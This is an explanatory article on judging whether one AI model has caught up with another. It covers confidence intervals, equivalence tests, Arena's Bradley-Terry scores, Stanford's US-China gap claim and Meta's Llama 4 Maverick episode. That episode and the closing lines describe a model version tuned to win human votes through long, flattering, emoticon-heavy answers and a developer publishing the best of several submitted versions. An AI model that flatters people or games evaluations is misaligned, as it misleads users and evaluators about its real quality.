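# When Matching the Frontier on One Benchmark Shows That an AI Model Has Caught Up

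## What it means to say one model has caught up with another

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or a fixed way of collecting judgements, that researchers use to score artificial intelligence (AI) models. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix or puzzles, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and journalists, investors and governments use them to judge who is ahead. Much of the debate over these scores is about whether a rival company or country has caught up with frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date.

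Claims about catching up vary in their wording and in what they compare. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reported OpenAI's announcement that its GPT-6 Astra had overtaken the rival company Anthropic and reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle-like games. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, asked whether open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are catching up as a class. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put the two companies on a balance scale with a model score of 174 on each side, added their revenues and valuations, and judged them "neck and neck".

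"Caught up" can mean that two models have equal scores on a test, or that they have equal ability at the kind of work the test samples, such as repairing software. It can also mean that they have equal ability across most of what people use such models for. Only the first can be checked directly against the recorded scores, and the other two have to be inferred.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards institute NIST, helped develop this distinction. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly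 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A small, steady lead on a fixed benchmark is a real difference on those questions, but a claim about similar questions must also allow for chance in which questions the benchmark included.

Showing that two models have equal overall ability requires evidence from outside the test, because skill in one area only loosely predicts skill in another. Across 34 models, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that a software-repair score predicts a score on hard science questions only to within about 16 points. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of benchmark criticism, quotes the stronger criticism that presenting a benchmark as general-purpose is "dangerous and deceptive".

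### Scores and their errors

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks. Its score is 80 percent, but another 100 tasks of the same kind might well have given 77 or 84. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, with a score of p on n tasks, the formula is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which here gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction produces the 95 percent confidence interval, in this case from 72 to 88 percent. The "95 percent" describes the method: an analyst who repeated the whole exercise many times would capture the true value in about 95 percent of the intervals. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

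These formulas are far older than language models. Miller (2024) set them out for AI researchers in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which described error bars as "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the true value as the average score across that population. This assumption is often untrue. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 17.1 percent had used random sampling even in part, while 12.3 percent had taken all their tasks from whatever datasets were easiest to get. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the draw but not for bias in how the questions were picked, so it is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

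A second model scores 78 percent. Someone who has only the two published scores must treat them as independent samples, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.1²), or about 5.8 points. The 95 percent interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −9 to +13 points. This interval includes zero, so the result does not establish a lead. It also includes a 13-point lead and a 9-point deficit, either of which would be a large gap between two frontier models, so the result does not establish parity.

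### Why "no significant difference" is not "equal"

A reporter who read only half of that result would write that there was "no significant difference" between the models, and most readers would take that to mean they were equal. In an ordinary significance test, the analyst assumes that the two models are the same and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong evidence against it. With few tasks, the data rarely provide such evidence.

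*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of AI agents for software work, calculates how large the gap between two agents' scores must be to count as statistically significant. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the only tasks that separate them are those where one succeeds and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to win any of these tasks. The probability that one agent wins all of five such tasks is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold. With six tasks it is 3.1 percent, so six tasks is the smallest gap that can be significant. On a set of 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, that is 12.5 percentage points. The gap usually has to be larger, because real agents each win some tasks that the other loses. In the study's simulations, the true gap had to be 20.7 points for the test to detect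 it four times in five. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, the minimum is 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents were 15.2 points apart, so no difference between two agents there could have been significant, however different their abilities.

Larger tests have the same problem with smaller score differences. *PolyRoute* (2026) introduces a 322-item benchmark on which the top five systems score within 2.8 points of one another, but it can reliably detect only differences of 3.6 points or more. The paper therefore treats a test of that size as unable to rank systems so close together.

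A company that wanted to report "no significant difference" from a rival could get that result by running fewer tasks. Medical statisticians have warned for decades that failing to reject "no difference" does not necessarily support a conclusion of equivalence, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) repeats the warning.

### Testing for equality

Drug makers routinely have to solve this problem. They must show that a new formulation works like the old one, and a small, noisy trial that finds no difference should not be enough. They usually use an equivalence test, most often the two one-sided tests procedure that Shieh credits to Schuirmann and Westlake.

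The analyst first fixes an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as no meaningful difference, such as 3 points. The starting assumption is now that the models differ by at least 3 points. The analyst then runs two tests, one to reject the possibility that model A is better by 3 points or more and one to reject the possibility that it is worse by 3 points or more. Each test carries a 5 percent risk of error. The analyst may declare the models equivalent within 3 points only if both possibilities are rejected.

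A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3. (It is 90 percent and not 95 because each one-sided test leaves 5 percent in its own tail.) For the models that scored 80 and 78 percent, that interval runs from about −7.5 to +11.5, so the result would show equivalence only if differences of up to about 11.5 points counted as negligible.

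Whether two models count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin chosen, so that choice needs to be justified. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether eight models that cluster together are equivalent. It uses 5 points because the next cluster is 30 to 48 points away, and repeats the analysis at 3 and 7 points so that readers can see the result under a stricter margin.

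A difference can also be detectable and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how 12 models do on puzzles in English and in Korean. Four of the models show a detectable gap between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 count as equivalent under the paper's 10-point margin. That margin is defensible there because it matches the width of the puzzle set's difficulty bands. A company that claimed to match a competitor to within 10 points would be claiming very little.

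### How many tasks equality takes

Suppose two models would both score 80 percent in the long run, and the margin is 3 points. How many tasks would a researcher need to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the models are equal? Statisticians call this chance the power of the test.

For the 90 percent interval to fit inside the margin, the observed difference must stay within 3 − 1.645 × SE points of zero, where SE is the standard error of the difference. Chance can push the observed difference too far in either direction, so the 20 percent risk of failure splits into 10 percent on each side, and on a normal curve the outer 10 percent begins 1.282 standard errors from the centre. Setting the two equal gives 3 = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE, so the standard error has to be about 1.02 points. In general, with margin m and variance V per task,

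n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / m²

If each model is tested on a separate sample of tasks, each contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so V is 0.32 and n is about 3,050 tasks per model.

If both models are tested on the same tasks, the calculation uses the difference between their results on each task, which is +1 when only the first succeeds, −1 when only the second does, and 0 when both succeed or both fail. For equally good models, the variance of that difference, V, is the share of tasks on which only one succeeds. If that share is 10 percent, V is 0.10 and about 950 tasks are enough.

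Testing both models on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison because neither model can score higher by getting an easier set. If two models each solved 80 percent of tasks and their successes were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of tasks, which is the 0.32 above. Real models tend to find the same tasks hard, so they disagree less, and Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free". In the example of 80 and 78 percent, suppose both models had taken the same 100 tasks and disagreed on ten, with the first solving six of those and the second solving four. The 95 percent interval would shrink from −9 to +13 down to about −4 to +8, which is still too wide to show parity within 3 points.

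The table applies the formula to other margins and rates of disagreement. The figures are numbers of tasks per model, assuming both models have a true score of 80 percent.

| Margin | Separate samples | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 27,400 | 17,100 | 8,600 |
| 3 points | 3,050 | 1,900 | 950 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 690 | 340 |

Many well-known tests are much smaller than this. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has 164, which at 10 percent disagreement could show equality only to within about 7 points. (Miller's paper contains a similar-looking figure, 969 questions, but that is the number needed to detect a 3-point gap under other assumptions. Its closeness to 950 is a coincidence.)

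These counts are also optimistic because they assume that the true difference is exactly zero. If one model is 1 point better, the requirement rises from 950 to about 1,550, and it grows without limit as the true gap nears the margin. It is higher still if the tasks come in groups that models tend to pass or fail together.

The benefit of pairing also depends on the 10 percent rate of disagreement. The best data on disagreement come from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which compared models with compressed copies of themselves, in which engineers had rounded the stored numbers to make the model cheaper to run. Pairing cut the number of tasks needed by a factor of between 2.3 and 14.7, depending on the benchmark. Rival models from different laboratories probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so pairing would save fewer tasks for them.

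Singh's data also include 145 exact ties among 1,707 comparisons on public benchmarks. In 128 of those ties, the two versions answered different questions correctly. In about 70% of comparisons, the data could show neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

### What a parity claim has to state

Few benchmark papers report what a reader would need to run any of these tests. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0 percent of their 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their sample runs from 2018 to 2024 and covers only leading conferences, so it leaves out the tests that companies release without peer review. For agents, part of the reason is cost, since every task may need a long run and paid access to a model. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench and four other influential agent benchmarks whose papers give scores without confidence intervals or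 significance tests. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance and ten gave no number. Singh calls none of the claims false and thinks several are very probably correct. Of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess, only one used fewer tasks than Singh's rough estimate of what a 2-point margin requires. None of the 16 came with the task-by-task results a reader would need to rerun the comparison.

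*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires at least a standard error or confidence interval with each summary score. That would be enough to redo the −9 to +13 calculation, but a paired comparison needs task-by-task results.

Anyone who says that one model has caught up with another should therefore be able to say which tasks they mean and whether the claim covers only those tasks, similar work or ability in general. They should also be able to say how close the scores must be and why. It also matters who chose the tasks and the margin and who ran the test, because most scores for frontier models come from the laboratories that built them and, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, independent checks arrive weeks to months later.

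Whether one model has caught up with another also depends on when they were tested and on which version of the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as an observation that depends on the model, the test version, the prompting, the computing budget, the grader and the date. A change in any of the other factors can change the gap between two models even if the models stay the same. Singh raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23 to 57 percent by changing only the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text. Costa compared seven models on two versions of a test of how long a task a model can complete, made by the evaluation group METR. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps between the models were about a fifth wider on the newer version.

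## The Stanford AI Index and its 2.7 percent gap

One headline finding of the *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), was that the "U.S.-China AI model performance gap has effectively closed." The evidence came from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where members of the public compare the answers of AI models. In March 2026 the highest-scoring American model there, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report gives the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7 percent. It adds that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of OpenAI's o1 in February 2025.

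The report also includes several warnings about this evidence. Right after the claim about China, the list of highlights mentions research suggesting that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site rather than general capability. Later pages add that people's preferences may not match correctness, that Arena's users may not be typical, that developers may be able to swap model variants privately, and that the confidence intervals of many top models overlap. The sentence about China includes none of these qualifications and refers to "performance" in general, so anyone who quotes it alone repeats a claim about overall ability that rests on one benchmark.

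### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the current system. The votes produce a list of wins, losses and ties between pairs of models.

Arena turns that list into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo first described in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

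P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

so equally strong models each win half the time, and only the difference a − b matters.

To find the strengths, Arena looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. For any set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for every vote, and the product of all those probabilities is the likelihood. In the notation of Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, a pair in which model i won w_ij times and model j won w_ji times contributes

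P(i beats j)^w_ij × P(j beats i)^w_ji

A computer adjusts the strengths until the product over all pairs is as large as possible. At that point, each model's predicted total number of wins equals its actual total. The scores of two models that have never met can still be compared through the opponents they share. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe this calculation as a logistic regression.

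With only two models the answer is easy to work out by hand. If A won 556 of 1,000 votes, the best-fitting difference in strength is ln(556/444), or 0.225. Numbers like that are awkward to read, so Arena multiplies them by 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant. On the new scale, 0.225 becomes 39 points, and a lead of Δ points means

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

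A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1. The 400 comes from chess ratings, which is why Stanford HAI calls the scores Elo ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the conversion "purely cosmetic". Arena first used Elo's system, which updates a rating after every game, but now fits all its votes at once.

The formula allows only wins and losses, but more than a third of Arena's votes have been ties, so Arena counts each tie as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues tried two older models that give ties their own probability and found errors of more than 10 percent in the predicted ties. A version that let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair cut those errors by a factor of about 100.

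The half-win rule affects how large a gap looks. Suppose that in 1,000 votes A wins 386, B wins 274 and 340 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 556 wins and a lead of 39 points. If Arena dropped the ties, A would have 58.5 percent of the remaining votes and a lead of about 60 points. The order of the models would barely change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of 1.8 million Arena votes, found a correlation of 0.999 between scores with and without the ties. But a correlation stays the same when every gap grows in proportion, so it can't show whether dropping ties changes the size of the gaps.

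Arena makes two further adjustments. Established models have far more votes than new ones, so since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has given match-ups less weight the more often they appear. The Bradley-Terry formula is an approximation, and the weights determine which match-ups it fits best. If the formula were exact, every match-up would imply the same model strengths, and the weighting would only add noise.

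The other adjustment is style control. People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so the fit estimates how many votes those features attract and removes their effect from the models' scores. Style-controlled scores have been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in the same way. Stanford HAI used these scores.

### The error in an Arena score

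For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its strength is roughly 2/√n, or 347/√n in Arena points. With 11,000 votes, the standard error is about 3.3 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about ±6.5. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, which reproduces the leaderboard, lists Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,462 ± 6 from about 11,000 votes, close to this estimate.

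Arena's own calculation is more careful. The textbook standard error for a fit of this kind assumes that the formula is true and that each vote counts once, and Arena's weights and half-wins violate both assumptions. Its current intervals rest on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, the broad class of estimates that come from minimising a total loss. The result is what statisticians call a robust or "sandwich" standard error, from a variance of the form

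variance = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

Here H measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values, and G measures how much individual votes actually vary in their pull on the scores. When the formula is true and the votes are unweighted, G equals H and the expression reduces to the textbook H⁻¹. Arena previously estimated the intervals by resampling its votes many times and measuring the spread of the results, which gave nearly the same intervals but took much more computation. Arena reports that the new weights widened the intervals, and it now also publishes the range of ranks that each model's interval allows.

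"Robust" here refers only to the noise. If the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong for some set of models, the sandwich formula gives a valid interval around the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score, but that score is itself wrong.

The sample output in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, shows how much the number of votes matters. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,098 and xAI's Grok 4 scores 1,093, with standard errors of about 8 points each. If the two estimates are independent, the 95 percent interval for Gemini's score minus Grok's runs from −17 to +26 points, which is too wide to establish either a lead or a tie.

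The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed is much clearer. Claude joined the board nine days before Dola-Seed, so Claude's interval was probably about as wide as Dola-Seed's. If both were ±6, the 95 percent interval for the 39-point gap runs from about 30 to 48. Even if both were twice as wide, the interval for the gap would stay well above zero. The American model's lead was therefore statistically significant by ordinary standards.

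### What 39 points is worth

Given its 39-point lead on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 is expected to win 55.6 percent of its votes against Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, or about 11 more than its rival out of every 100. This counts a tie as half a vote for each model and assumes that the two answers have the same style.

The 2.7 percent has no such meaning. It is 39 divided by 1,464, and that division only makes sense on a scale where 0 means none of the thing being measured. Arena's scale has no such zero. As Ameli and colleagues explain, adding the same number to every model's strength leaves every prediction unchanged, so votes can determine only the differences between models. Someone therefore has to choose a reference score. Arena set an older open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). *AI Isn't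 Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* set an early GPT-4 at 1,000 instead, and *RSI Arena* set the average model at 1,000.

The percentage gap depends on where Arena sets the zero point of its scale. If every Arena score were 1,000 points lower, Claude would lead by 503 to 464, or 8.4 percent. If every score were 1,000 points higher, the lead would be 1.6 percent. If Arena had put Dola-Seed at 100, Claude would have 139, a lead of 39 percent. Claude's predicted share of votes against Dola-Seed is 55.6 percent in every case.

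The percentage also depends on which model's score is the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the March 2026 gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another. The gap is 49 points, which is 3.3 percent of the leader's score of 1,503 and 3.4 percent of the follower's 1,454.

Converting points into votes also shows how much evidence a given gap needs. Suppose two models meet only each other, and a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the leader's advantage at the usual 5 percent level. If the leader's true share of the votes is p, the number needed is about

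n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For a 39-point gap, p is 0.556 and n is about 620. For an 8-point gap, the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's best model in the Stanford figures, p is 0.512 and n is about 15,000. Showing equality also takes many votes. By the equivalence formula used earlier for tasks, two equal models would need about 10,000 direct votes to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are within 10 points of each other. Arena's models meet many opponents, so few pairs collect that many direct votes, and the comparison relies on the Bradley-Terry formula to make up for the missing ones.

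### When one number per model is not enough

If A beats B in 60 percent of votes and B beats C in 60 percent, the formula multiplies the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and predicts that A beats C in 69 percent. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. When different voters care about different things, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each with 60 percent of the votes. Each model then wins half of its votes overall, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every pair, although every pair splits 60 to 40.

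According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026), a Bradley-Terry fit to preferences with cycles gives the nearest set of preferences without them, which can distort the ranking. The paper's own data concern dominance among animals. For Arena, the best evidence of misfit concerns closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. For different models from the same laboratory, the figure was 1.12. The paper suggests that voters judge near-copies only on the few details that differ. The effect makes a company's new model look closer to its old one than direct votes would show, but it matters less for a comparison between Anthropic and ByteDance.

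The mix of voters and prompts matters more for a comparison between countries. A Bradley-Terry score averages over whoever voted and whatever they asked. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorted Arena's prompts by topic and found that about 30 percent concerned programming and software, while more than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there". Easy prompts shrink the gaps between models. If half of all requests were so easy that users picked a winner at random, a model that won 61 percent of the other half would win only 55.6 percent overall, and its lead would be about 79 points on the harder requests but only 39 overall. Consistent with this, Arena reports that the 5.5 percent of prompts it classes as expert-level, which have their own leaderboard, separate models more sharply.

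*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that language was the main source of disagreement among Arena's voters, and that votes within one language were much more uniform. It concludes that a single global ranking is uninformative about individual votes. Part of that is unavoidable, since even a perfectly accurate 39-point lead predicts a single vote correctly only 55.6 percent of the time. The finding about language is harder to dismiss, because the mix of languages can change which model leads. A model that wins 60 percent of votes against a rival on English prompts and 40 percent on Chinese ones would lead by 39 points if 78 percent of prompts were in English and the rest in Chinese. The two would tie if the languages were equally common, and the rival would lead if most prompts were in Chinese. A national comparison on Arena therefore depends on who uses Arena.

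That population also changes over time. In May 2026, after Stanford HAI had collected its scores, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. These battles have longer, harder prompts and more coding. They also have no ties, because users who cannot choose skip the vote, and by the arithmetic above, dropping ties widens the gaps between models. Arena corrected for two new biases in these votes, one of which favoured the model on the left of the screen. Gaps measured before and after the change are still not strictly comparable, because they reflect different mixtures of requests.

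### Frequent wins and higher averages

Even with one population and no cycles, the model that wins most votes may not be the better one on average. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a paper about ranking robot control programs, constructs an example in which Bradley-Terry gives the wrong order no matter how much data it has.

Suppose three programs attempt a task and each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1. A weak program scores 1 in 30 percent of attempts, an erratic program scores 1 in 70 percent, and both score 0 otherwise. A steady program scores 0.8 half the time and 0.9 the other half. Their averages are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.85, so the steady program is the best. In each comparison, the program with the higher score gets the vote, and ties are broken at random.

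The erratic program beats the steady one whenever it scores 1, which is 70 percent of the time. It also beats the weak program in 70 percent of comparisons when ties are broken at random, and the steady program beats the weak one at the same rate. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these rates puts the erratic program about 100 Arena points above the steady one, even though the erratic program's average score is 0.15 lower. More data narrows the confidence intervals without correcting this order, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out the problem.

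Other ranking formulas would not necessarily help. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, describe several alternatives, including a model's average win rate against all the others, and stress that no single ranking method is best on every criterion. In the robot example, the average win rates are 70 percent for the erratic program, 50 for the steady one and 30 for the weak one, which gives the same wrong order. The information is lost before any formula is applied, because a vote records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. A chatbot that usually gives slightly more pleasing answers but occasionally gives a disastrous one would benefit in the same way.

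It is hard to say how often this happens on Arena. The example needs an unusual combination of scores, and it assumes that an average score exists. Badithela and colleagues accept that chatbots differ from robots on the second point. An observer can see whether a robot folded the towel, but many answers to a request may be equally good, and their quality has no precise measure. Badithela and colleagues therefore think Bradley-Terry is useful for Arena.

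### What the scores are good for

Most of what people ask a chatbot for has no answer key. Tests with fixed answers can measure whether a model solves an equation, but they have little to offer on whether its travel advice was helpful or its letter well written. Arena's votes cover such requests, and they come from people who wanted the answer. New prompts also arrive all the time, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions in advance. (Some do repeat. In July 2025 Arena reported that its limit on very common prompts removes around 10 percent of votes.)

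The scores also predict head-to-head votes well, as they were designed to. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the critique behind Stanford HAI's warning about adaptation, accepts that Bradley-Terry estimates are well calibrated when the method's conditions hold. Those conditions fail most clearly between related models, where *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that predicted odds were about 9 percent too close to even on votes not used to fit the scores. With an error of that size, a predicted 55.6 percent win rate would actually be 57.7 percent. Correcting for it barely changed the leaderboard's order.

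The more serious doubts concern how models got their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that extra Arena data can improve a model's results on Arena-style tests. A company can also test several private versions and publish the best, as Meta's Llama 4 later illustrates. Better statistical analysis of the votes would not fix either problem.

### Whether the gap had closed

Stanford HAI did not say how small a gap counts as "effectively closed", but its own figures suggest how loosely it used the phrase. The table adds the predicted share of votes to Stanford HAI's reported Arena gaps.

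| Comparison | Gap in points | Stanford HAI's percentage | Leader's share of votes | Stanford HAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open-weight models, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51.0% | "briefly closing" |
| US and China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% | "briefly matched" |
| US and China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% | "effectively closed" |
| Closed and open-weight models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57.0% | "reopened" |

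The report calls a 39-point gap closed and a 49-point gap reopened, although the two differ by only 1.4 percentage points of the vote. It also counts the gap between the United States and China as closed in a month when it was almost eight times as large as thirteen months earlier.

An equivalence test would require an explicit choice of margin. With intervals of ±6 for each model, the 90 percent interval for the American lead runs from about 32 to 46 points. The two models would count as equivalent only under a margin wider than 46 points, which would treat a 56.6 to 43.4 split of the vote as no meaningful difference. That might be reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions, who would prefer the weaker model's answer almost as often, but nobody has argued for such a margin as a measure of national capability.

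Someone could also use the same scores to argue that China is behind. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the top American score rose from 1,405 to 1,503, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is roughly five months of progress. This estimate is crude because it assumes a steady rate from only two scores, and during that period Arena changed how it weights votes.

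## Llama 4 Maverick: the best of many versions

The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that a company submits one model and accepts the score it gets. Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed what can happen when a company picks from several versions instead.

On 5 April Meta released two open-weight models, Scout and the larger Maverick. Its announcement, quoted in programmer Simon Willison's *llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it second on the leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and just above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks*. A model that anyone could download seemed to have nearly caught up with the best closed one.

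But the version that scored 1,417 points was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation and which people could not download. After testers noticed the difference, Arena added the public version, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement of 8 April that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

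Meta said it had been experimenting, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and its announcement had called the version it entered in Arena experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running the models. His response did not address the complaint about Arena, which was about the version Meta had entered. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but Meta's own announcement supports his claim about the different models.

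Arena changed its rules, and its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, requires companies that want a score listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. They must also make the model public within two weeks. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

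Thirty-second place was not a reliable measure of Maverick's general ability either. The Decoder pointed out that many scores were very close and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several standard tests into an index, initially gave the public Maverick 49 points, one fewer than GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at the time of its release, on an index built from many benchmarks. Maverick did much worse on a test of understanding long stories, scoring 28.1 percent on the longest texts, compared with 90.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, these results suggest that Maverick was a good model but some way behind the frontier.

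### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Choosing the highest-scoring version would have raised the published score even if the versions had been identical, because the highest of several noisy test scores tends to be one that chance pushed upwards. Economists call a similar error in auctions the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

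Suppose a company's model has a true Arena score of 1,400. The company submits ten copies of it under ten anonymous names, and each copy collects about 1,900 votes, which gives each score a standard error of 8 points. Each measured score is then 1,400 plus a chance error, and the ten errors average out to about zero. The largest of them does not. For ten independent draws from a normal curve, the largest lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so the best copy scores

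1,400 + 1.54 × 8 ≈ 1,412

The company publishes the highest score, 1,412, and withdraws the other nine copies. The published score is about 12 points too high, even though nobody has cast a false vote.

The table shows how the error grows with the number of copies. The last column gives the chance that the highest-scoring copy beats an equally good rival submitted only once. With ten copies and one rival, each of the eleven entries is equally likely to score highest, so the chance is 10 in 11.

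| Identical copies | Average overstatement, standard error 8 | Chance of beating an equally good single entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 points | 67% |
| 5 | 9.3 points | 83% |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 91% |
| 27 | 16.0 points | 96% |
| 50 | 18.0 points | 98% |

The overstatement is proportional to the standard error. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena to list a score, the standard error is about 11 points and the highest score among ten copies is about 17 points too high.

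Publishing only the best of several copies also makes the confidence interval misleading. An ordinary 95 percent interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5 percent of the time. For the best of ten copies, this happens 22 percent of the time, because only one copy needs an unusually high score. A company whose model was 12 points behind a rival's could therefore expect to look level with it after testing ten copies, with an interval that seemed to support this.

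### When the versions really differ

The versions a company submits are usually candidates from late in development that it trained somewhat differently, rather than identical copies. Some are better than others, so picking the highest score selects partly for luck and partly for quality.

Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score again has a standard error of 8. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 8²), or 21.5 points, and the best of them is on average 1.54 × 21.5 = 33 points above the family's average. True differences between versions account for 400/464, or 86 percent, of the variance in measured scores, and on average for the same share of the winner's lead. The winner is therefore about 28.5 points better than the average version, and its score overstates its quality by about 4.5 points. If Arena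 tested it again on new votes, its score would fall by about 4.5 points on average.

Whether those 28.5 points are progress depends on how the versions differ. A version can score higher because it gets more facts right, which makes it a better model, or because it flatters more or uses more emoticons, which Arena's voters like.

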